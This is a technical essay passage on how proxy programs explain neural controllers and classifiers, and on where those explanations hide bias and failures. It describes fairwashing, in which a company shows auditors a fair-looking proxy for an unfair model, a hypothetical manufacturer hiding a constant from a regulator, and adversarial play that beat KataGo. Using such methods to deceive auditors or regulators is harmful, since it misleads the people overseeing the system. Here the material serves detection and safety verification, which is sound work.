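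Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a simple equation that connects these errors to bias. Let the *disparity* be the average output for group 1 minus the average output for group 0, and let the error be the proxy's output minus the model's output, with its sign. Then

proxy's disparity − model's disparity = average error in group 1 − average error in group 0

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of group 0, a disparity of 20 points. A proxy matches the model except that it rejects 5 per cent of group 1 whom the model approves, and approves 5 per cent of group 0 whom the model rejects. The proxy's approval rates are therefore 55 and 45 per cent, a disparity of only 10 points. It still agrees with the model 95 per cent of the time in both groups, so an auditor who compared the agreement rates would find no difference. The signed errors in the approval rates,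 −5 and +5 points, would reveal the problem.

The percentages in these studies do not apply to controllers, but the equation does, because it is arithmetic that works for any numerical output. For the car, the groups could be the two sides of the road. Suppose the network steers back towards the centreline with a strength of 0.5 from one side and 0.3 from the other, while the proxy uses 0.4 on both. The proxy is off by 0.1 on each side, but it does not show the difference between them. A developer would notice this omission by reporting the average signed error for each side along with the mean absolute error.

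The groups could also be wet and dry roads, or daylight and darkness. A dataset of loan applicants stays the same whichever model someone tests on it, but a controller affects how often the car visits each kind of state. If the network keeps to one side of the road, a recording of its driving will contain few states from the other side, and the proxy may fit badly there. A bias in the controller can therefore make the proxy less reliable in the states that would reveal the bias.

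### Fair-looking proxies for unfair models

The proxies discussed so far hid biases by accident, but someone can also choose a proxy because it hides one. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They imagine a company whose customers complain of unfair decisions and ask for an explanation. The company keeps its unfair model and shows the customers a readable proxy that looks fairer.

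To show that this is possible, they wrote an algorithm called LaundryML, which searches for rule lists, or chains of if-then rules. It gives each list a score, and lower scores are better:

score = (1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · number of rules

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the list and the model give different predictions. Unfairness is the absolute difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. The company chooses β, which sets how much looking fair counts, and λ, which sets the penalty for long lists.

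Suppose two lists have equal length. The more faithful list disagrees with the model in 5 per cent of cases and has an unfairness of 0.13. The fairer-looking list disagrees in 9 per cent and has an unfairness of 0.06. Without the length penalty, which is the same for both, their scores are 0.058 and 0.087 when β is 0.1, so the more faithful list has the better, lower score. When β is 0.5, the scores are 0.090 and 0.075, and the fairer-looking list has the better score.

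Aïvodji and colleagues ran LaundryML on two real datasets. In each case, the unfair model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, they picked the one that agreed with it most often.

| Prediction | Groups compared | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rule list | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
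| Reoffending within two years | Racial groups | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The income list is a convincing but misleading explanation of its model. A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input to the original model but the least important input to the list. The reoffending list is much less convincing because it disagrees with its model in one case out of four, and an auditor who asked for its fidelity could reasonably reject it.

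The equation from Balagopalan and colleagues shows why a proxy can agree closely with its model and still hide much of the model's disparity between two groups. The most it can hide is the sum of its disagreement rates in the two groups. If the income list disagrees with its model in 9.2 per cent of cases in each group, it could in principle hide up to 18.4 percentage points, which is more than the model's disparity of 13 points.

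A later study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), covered four datasets, four kinds of black box and four definitions of unfairness, and found closer matches. Its logistic regression proxies had less than half the black box's unfairness while agreeing with it more than 92 per cent of the time for income, 96 per cent for bank marketing, 81 per cent for reoffending and 90 per cent for credit default. The manipulation reduced fidelity only slightly compared with proxies fitted without a fairness constraint.

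An auditor who tries the proxy on new people may still fail to catch the company. In the 2021 study, Aïvodji and colleagues found that the proxies kept much the same balance of fidelity and unfairness on people whose data had not been used to fit them. A proxy made for one model could also pass as an explanation of another. For example, one that agreed with a neural network 95 per cent of the time agreed with three other kinds of model 93 to 95 per cent of the time. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the old explanation.

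### A flattering steering program

None of these studies manipulated a proxy for a controller, but the steering program shows how easy it could be. Suppose a manufacturer has to show a regulator that its car does not favour one side of the road. It deletes the constant and presents

δ = 0.207 · η − 0.313 · d

This program looks perfectly balanced, but its output differs from the original program's by 0.272 in every state. If Shi and colleagues rescaled the error by the regulator's full range of 20 units, the deletion would add at most 0.272 / 20 = 0.014 to the error, raising it from 0.07 to no more than 0.084. That would still be the lowest error among their eight systems, as the next lowest is 0.10.

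Even at an honest manufacturer, an engineer who likes tidy formulas might drop a small constant because the error barely changes, and a search that penalises long programs could drop it automatically. The regulator would see the same balanced program in either case.

If the rescaling range was only 1.9 units, deleting the constant could increase the error by as much as 0.14, tripling it, and the deletion would be much easier to notice. The missing range therefore affects both how a developer should interpret the constant and how easily someone could hide it.

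Detecting a misleading program also depends on access to the network. A developer can query the network on mirror-image states and compare its outputs, so she can soon discover that the program is misleading. A regulator who receives only the program and a fidelity figure can't make that comparison.

### Detecting a manipulated proxy

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) review two proposals for detecting fairwashing. One compares a proxy's fidelity across groups, on the theory that a manipulated proxy has to misrepresent some people more than others. But a large gap can be a false alarm, because any imperfect proxy can have one, and Balagopalan and colleagues found large gaps in proxies that nobody had manipulated. The lender's proxy, with 95 per cent agreement in both groups, shows that a small gap doesn't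 clear the company either unless the auditor also looks at the signed errors.

The other proposal is to measure how much room there is for manipulation. In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues did this by setting a required level of fidelity and searching for the least unfair proxy that reached it. If even that proxy is about as unfair as the black box, fairwashing with that type of proxy will fail. The company can choose a fair proxy if close-fitting ones vary in how fair they are. The team found a wider range of unfairness for the income data than for the reoffending data, which fits their finding that the income model was easier to fairwash.

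A developer can apply the same idea to the steering program by asking which constants are compatible with an error of at most 0.10, the level that Shi and colleagues report for the quadcopter. The program's error is 0.07, so it can rise by 0.03. With a rescaling range of 20, she can change the constant by 0.6 in either direction, to anything from −0.87 to 0.33. Programs that pull the car to opposite sides of the road would then count as good matches, so the sign of the constant would not be evidence about the network. With a range of 1.9, changing the constant alone allows only −0.33 to −0.21, although refitting the other coefficients might widen that interval.

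This calculation shows whether someone could have chosen a flattering proxy, but not whether anyone did. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on examples of honest and dishonest proxies might recognise manipulated ones, but they did not build such a classifier. They studied only yes-or-no predictions and left continuous outputs, such as steering commands, to future work.

As of 2026, Hinns and colleagues report that no method can rule out fairwashing in general. Their experiments concern *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender rejects a woman and tells her she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. The lender does not mention that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

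They tested whether an auditor with different amounts of access could detect this kind of selection. Detection was very difficult even with full access to the procedure, because reasonable choices of method and settings already produce such varied explanations that a deliberately selected one does not stand out on the usual measures of quality.

Proxy programs are a different kind of explanation, but they allow similar choices. A manufacturer can run Synthify with several random seeds, get a different constant each time and publish the one it prefers. Hinns and colleagues recommend prioritising reproducibility, standard methods and limits on the procedure over detecting manipulation afterwards. Before the search, the car's manufacturer could commit to a sketch, a set of starting states, a stopping rule and a list of random seeds, and then publish every resulting program. If it also let the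 regulator query the network, she could measure the offset from mirror-image states herself, without working out why the manufacturer preferred one program to another.

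## What a proxy shows and hides about vulnerabilities

A *vulnerability* is a situation that the system can reach, by chance or through someone's deliberate action, and in which the controller fails. For example, a controller can treat both sides of the road alike and still drive into the canal from certain starting states. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers can identify vulnerabilities by reading a proxy's simple logic. Their experiments instead support using the proxy in a search that runs it repeatedly, without anyone having to read it.

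### How the search works

Falsification needs a score for how close each run came to breaking the safety specification. For a single limit, the score is the smallest gap between the measured quantity and the limit during the run. If the car's greatest distance from the centreline is 1.7 metres, its score for the 2.0-metre limit is 0.3. If that distance is 2.1 metres, the score is −0.1. Any negative score means a violation. When a specification has several parts, the overall score is the lowest of their scores.

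Synthify uses *simulated annealing* to look for low scores. It runs the car from a random starting state, changes that state slightly and runs the car again. If the score falls, it keeps the change. If the score rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that drops as the search goes on. A change that raises the score by 0.1 has a 37 per cent chance of being kept when T is 0.1 but less than 1 per cent when T is 0.02. The search therefore moves freely between starting states at first and later concentrates on those that seem most likely to lead to low scores.

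The car's specification has four parts, because the heading and the distance each have an upper and a lower limit. A search that follows the overall score tends to repeatedly violate the part that is easiest to violate. Synthify instead targets one part, which it picks at random 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it picks the part with the lowest score so far.

### Violations on eight systems

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, a prize-winning falsification tool that also uses simulated annealing but runs the real network throughout. They gave each tool 50 trials on each system and repeated the experiment ten times. Synthify found a violation in every trial.

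| System | PSY-TaLiRo: trials with a violation | PSY-TaLiRo: parts violated | Synthify: parts violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 99.8% | 50.0% | 98.6% |
| Pendulum | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Quadcopter | 99.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Self-driving car | 96.2% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Lane keeping | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Four-car platoon | 42.0% | 7.1% | 76.4% |
| Eight-car platoon | 0% | 0% | 81.0% |
| Oscillator | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
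| Average | 54.5% | 35.3% | 83.9% |

These strong results apply to the real networks, because Synthify reports a violation only if the network also breaks the specification from the same starting state.

On the car, PSY-TaLiRo found violations of only the two heading limits, which hints that the steering program's angle is in radians. In radians, the heading score can't exceed 1.57, so near the centreline it is usually the lowest score and the search follows it. If the angle were in degrees, the heading score would start near 90, and the search would have followed the distance score instead.

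Some of the car's failures are more serious than slightly crossing the edge of the road. In a further test, the specification allowed the car to leave the road as long as it returned within 20 steps. Synthify found violations in every trial and PSY-TaLiRo in two-thirds of them, so from some starting states the network takes the car off the road and doesn't bring it back in time.

Speed was the original reason for using a proxy. Running the network took 79 per cent of PSY-TaLiRo's time on the car. On the five systems where both tools found violations, Synthify finished its 50 trials in 97 seconds on average, and PSY-TaLiRo took 543. But speed can't explain why Synthify succeeded more often, because both tools had the same number of trials.

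Shi and colleagues also tested Synthify with individual components removed. Without the proxy, the share of successful trials fell to 51.7 per cent. Without the random choice of parts, it stayed at 100 per cent, but the search broke only 46.0 per cent of the parts. The proxy therefore accounts for most of the extra success, and the choice of parts for much of the variety. Shi and colleagues do not explain why searching with a cruder controller finds more of the network's failures in the same number of trials. A linear program may give the search a smoother score to follow, but they did not test this.

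Without refinement, the success rate fell to 87.5 per cent and the share of parts violated fell by 12.5 percentage points. Both drops equal one-eighth, as if the search had failed completely on one system where it normally breaks every part. The most likely candidates are the quadcopter and the car, since the oscillator had no false alarms to refine on. If this guess is right, the original program for one of them led the search only to false alarms, and a developer who looked for weaknesses in that program would have found flaws in the program, not in the controller.

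Shi and colleagues kept only the eight systems with known failures, so their experiments show little about how Synthify performs on a network that looks safe. The seven networks they left out each completed 1,000 simulated runs without failing, but they could still be unsafe. A network that fails in 0.3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 without a failure.

### When the search finds nothing

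A confirmed violation shows that the network can fail, but a search that finds none with the proxy proves nothing about the network. Even a search with the real network can miss failures. PSY-TaLiRo found no violations in 500 trials each on the pendulum, the lane-keeping system and the eight-car platoon, although all three networks can fail.

A longer search with a proxy may not help at all. Suppose a car's distance from the centreline changes from d to d + δ at each step. The network steers by δ = −0.4·d, except when d is between 1.50 and 1.52 metres, where a fault makes it steer outwards by δ = +0.4·d. A car at 1.51 metres moves to 2.11 metres in one step and is off the road. From any other position on the road, the car moves 40 per cent closer to the centreline at each step and never enters the faulty band.

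The obvious proxy is δ = −0.4·d, which matches the network everywhere outside the band. It keeps the car on the road from every starting position, so a search using this proxy would find no crashes. Refinement wouldn't help, because this proxy never produces false alarms.

A developer who runs the real network from random positions has a much better chance of finding the band. It covers 2 centimetres of a 4-metre road, or 0.5 per cent of the starting positions, so she has a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once in 600 random starts. She could use the proxy to find likely failures quickly and also spend some time running the network directly, since those runs don't depend on how good the proxy is.

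### Failures too rare for a fidelity test

A fidelity test can overlook a vulnerability in much the same way. The test of the eight proxies ran for 1,000 time steps. Suppose that a network has a failure region, a set of states in which it gives a dangerous command, and that ordinary driving reaches this region once in 100,000 steps on average. If each step is an independent chance to enter it, the probability of missing it in 1,000 steps is

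(1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.99

A developer who did ten separate runs of that length would have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, and would need roughly 300,000 steps for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Real steps aren't independent, which makes the problem worse. If the car spends the same overall share of time in the region but stays for 20 steps on each visit, it enters only once in 2 million steps, so the probability that a 1,000-step test misses the region rises to about 0.9995.

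A longer test might include the failure, but it would barely change the average error. After rescaling, the two controllers' outputs can differ by at most 1 at any step, so a region visited once in 100,000 steps can add at most 0.00001 to the mean absolute error. For the car, the error would rise from 0.07 to at most 0.07001. To find the failure, a developer has to look at the largest errors, or at the errors in states chosen because they are dangerous.

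Such a failure isn't negligible once a controller is in wide use. A car making 200-step drives would meet it about once in 500 drives. If 10,000 cars each made one such drive a day, together they would meet it about 20 times a day.

An adversary can deliberately search for situations that a controller handles badly. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program won nearly all its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it. It won by leading KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged, including some in which KataGo failed to defend a large ring of stones. Researchers later trained Go programs to resist such attacks, but new adversaries still beat them.

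Strong players rarely create these positions against each other, so a proxy fitted to ordinary games could match nearly all of KataGo's moves without reproducing the weakness. If the proxy happened to defend the ring correctly, it would make KataGo look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues found the weakness by playing against KataGo itself. A developer who expects adversaries also needs to test the system directly, because an adversary can steer it into states that rarely occur in normal use.

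### Overruling the network with altered rules

Researchers can use a proxy to design experiments on the network. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from a trained network, alters them, and lets the altered rules override the network while it controls the system. If the reward goes up, the network's decisions were poor in the states where the rules overrode it.

To obtain the rules, they run the network and group the states it visits into clusters. They generate new states around the cluster centres, so that the most visited states don't dominate, and query the network on them. They then fit a decision tree in which each test can use a weighted sum of several inputs and each leaf contains a linear formula for the command. Finally, they merge neighbouring leaves when one formula can serve both, and refit the rules on states where the rules' commands differ greatly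 from the network's.

A proxy program for Mountain Car, a valley-climbing task, can have only two rules. One sets the acceleration to 0.8·x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6·x − 0.5·v − 0.9, where x is the rescaled position and v the rescaled velocity. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that these rules perform as well as the network.

On nine simulated tasks, the rules earned between 78 and 103 per cent of the network's reward. By the team's count, they averaged 24 coefficients and conditions for Mountain Car but 3,215 for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot.

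The team altered the rules by mirroring them. They changed the sign of one or more inputs in a rule's condition and kept the formula for the command. For example, a rule that applies when a joint is bent to the right would instead apply when the joint is bent to the left. They ran each network alone for 1,500 episodes and then for 500 episodes with each of 25 randomly chosen sets of mirrored rules. If no set raised the reward significantly, they extracted a larger set of rules and tried again.

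The table gives the range of success rates across the four tested ways of choosing which rules and inputs to mirror, and the largest gain from any of them. It leaves out Mountain Car and the pendulum, whose networks were already optimal.

| Task | Runs in which mirrored rules helped | Largest gain in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 67–100% | 8.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 22–33% | 18% |
| Inverted double pendulum | 50–67% | 5.0% |
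| Reacher (a robot arm) | 0% | None |
| Swimmer | 67–100% | 2.5% |
| Hopper | 100% | 5.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 67–100% | 2.9% |

Repeated testing could account for some of these successes. If each size of rule set has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, five sizes have a combined chance of about 23 per cent, close to the success rate for the inverted pendulum. But Reacher had no successes, which suggests that false positives were less common than this, and chance can't plausibly explain the results for Hopper. Ordinary decision trees did about as well on four of the tasks, but were generally much larger.

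This method can work even when the rules imitate the network only loosely. For Hopper, rules that divided the states into two regions were enough to find an improvement in up to 67 per cent of runs. The evidence comes from the network's own performance with and without the rule, so even a crude proxy can point to a real weakness. As with falsification, failing to find a weakness tells us little about whether one exists. The Reacher networks may have weaknesses that no mirrored rule would expose.

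"Weakness" here means that the system earned less reward than it could have, which is not necessarily dangerous. To look for vulnerabilities in the car, a developer could replace the reward with the falsification score and check whether a mirrored rule keeps the car further from the canal.

She should also be careful when explaining any improvement. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suspect that a network which benefits from a mirrored rule hasn't fully learned the task's symmetry. But keeping the formula unchanged doesn't always produce a mirror image. The steering program outputs −0.48 at an angle of 0.5 and a distance of 1.0, so a symmetric controller would output +0.48 at an angle of −0.5 and a distance of −1.0. The same formula gives −0.06 there because of its constant. A rule like this might improve the driving for reasons unrelated to symmetry.

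### When a safety proof carries over to the network

A short program is much easier to prove safe than a network. The proof applies to the network only if the network's commands stay close enough to the program's in every state that matters.

Suppose that the car's distance from the centreline shrinks by a tenth at each step when the proxy steers, so that d(t+1) = 0.9·d(t). A car that starts on the road then stays on it. Let ε be the largest difference between the network's command and the proxy's anywhere on the road, and suppose that one unit of steering moves the car one metre sideways per step. When the network steers,

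|d(t+1)| ≤ 0.9 · |d(t)| + ε

At the edge of the road, the proxy brings the car back from 2.0 metres to 1.8, which leaves a safety margin of 0.2 metres. If ε is below 0.2, any step the network takes that starts on the road also ends on it, so the car never leaves the road. Small errors can still accumulate and take the network's car far from the proxy's, but only within the road.

The general argument needs a set R of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state. The developer has to prove two things:

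- The proxy keeps the system inside R even if someone adds an error of up to ε to each of its commands.
- The network's command differs from the proxy's by at most ε in every state in R.

Together these statements guarantee that the network never leaves R. The second has to hold everywhere in R, but not outside it, because the system never gets there.

An average error can't replace this bound. A network might differ from the proxy by only 0.01 on average but by 0.5 when the car is 1.9 metres from the centreline. The proxy would bring the car back to 1.71 metres, but the network could send it to 2.21 metres. Shi and colleagues report average errors and no worst-case bound, so a proof that the steering program is safe wouldn't cover the car's network.

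Testing more states doesn't provide the bound by itself either, because the largest error could lie between two tested states. Suppose the developer tests the example car every 10 centimetres across the road and finds no difference above 0.08 between the two commands. Every position is within 5 centimetres of a tested one, so if she can also prove that the difference never changes by more than 2 units per metre, it can't exceed 0.08 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.18 anywhere. That is below 0.2, so the proof holds. She couldn't prove that limit on the rate of change for the network with the faulty band, because its command jumps by 1.2 at the edge of the band.

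Tools that analyse a network's weights could check the bound without a grid. One of them, Reluplex, can analyse networks of rectified linear units, and researchers have used it to verify properties of a collision-avoidance system. The difference between such a network and a linear proxy is also piecewise linear, so this kind of tool could in principle establish ε. The developer would then be analysing the network directly, which the proxy was meant to avoid, but she would only need to check single commands, because the proof about the proxy would cover the car's long-term behaviour.

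### A verified program as a shield

The creators of the car benchmark took another route in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that a program is safe and run it alongside the network as a *shield*, which replaces any command that would take the system out of a region they have proved safe. Zhu and colleagues state that a safety proof for the program does not automatically extend to the network. Their method works as follows:

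1. Search for the coefficients of a linear program by random perturbation. Score each candidate by how closely its commands match the network's in the states the candidate visits, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state.
2. Look for a proof that the program is safe from all the starting states.
3. If no proof turns up, pick one starting state, restrict the search to a smaller range around it and repeat the first two steps. Continue until the proven regions cover every starting state. The final program has one branch for each region.
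4. While the network is in control, predict the state that its next command would produce. If that state is inside a proven region, carry out the command. If not, carry out the program's command instead.

The proof in step 2 is a *barrier certificate*, a function E of the state that meets three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- E(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from state s to state s′.

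A system that starts with E at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state, since E would have to rise. Suppose the car with d(t+1) = 0.9·d(t) starts within 1 metre of the centreline and is unsafe at 2 metres or more. The function E = d² − 2 meets all three conditions. It is at most −1 at the start and at least 2 in the unsafe states, and it never increases because each step multiplies d² by 0.81.

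The proven region is where E ≤ 0, or within about 1.41 metres of the centreline. If the car is at 1.3 metres and the network's next command would move it to 1.5, the shield uses the program's command instead, which moves the car to 1.17. The shield leaves commands that keep the car inside the region unchanged, so the network keeps most of its performance.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on all 15 systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. Eight of the networks failed at least once when they ran alone. The shields prevented all these failures, at the following cost for six of the systems:

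| System | Failures without the shield | Shield interventions | Added running time | Time to synthesise the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 609 s |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 185 s |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 1,107 s |
| Cart and pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 998 s |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 1,217 s |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 618 s |

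The car's network in this experiment had two hidden layers, so it isn't quite the one Synthify tested. Its shield intervened about once in 21,000 steps. Replacing the network with the program would have been safe, but the car would have taken much longer to settle into steady driving. The shielded network took 146 steps on average, while the program alone took 514.

A shield can also adapt an existing network to a new requirement. When Zhu and colleagues added an obstacle to the road, a larger car network trained without one failed 203 times. They synthesised a new shield in 392 seconds, without retraining the network, and it prevented those failures. But the shield intervened 108,320 times, so the program was making a noticeable share of the decisions.

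The guarantee depends on the model of the plant. The shield uses equations of motion to predict the next state, and the proof allows for disturbances only up to a stated size. If ice makes the car slide further than the equations allow, the shield may approve a command that takes the car off the road.

A good shield can be a poor explanation of its network because of the penalty in step 1. If the network drives towards the canal from some state, a faithful proxy should do the same, but the penalty steers the search away from any program that does. So the program is likely to differ from the network in the states a developer most needs to understand. Zhu and colleagues saw this effect in the oscillator, where the penalty put the program's safety ahead of its similarity to the network. About a quarter of the shield's interventions there were unnecessary.

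They also suggest that people can use such programs to interpret the network. One pendulum program computes −12.05·η − 5.87·ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity, so it pushes back harder the further the pendulum leans and the faster it falls. This describes the program correctly, but the shield works whether or not the network responds to the angle in the same way.

The record of interventions is more useful for investigating the network. Each entry marks a state in which the network's command would have taken the car out of the proven region, which narrows 5 million decisions down to 236. A developer can replay these without the shield to see which end in the canal, then test the network's activations in those states to find out why.
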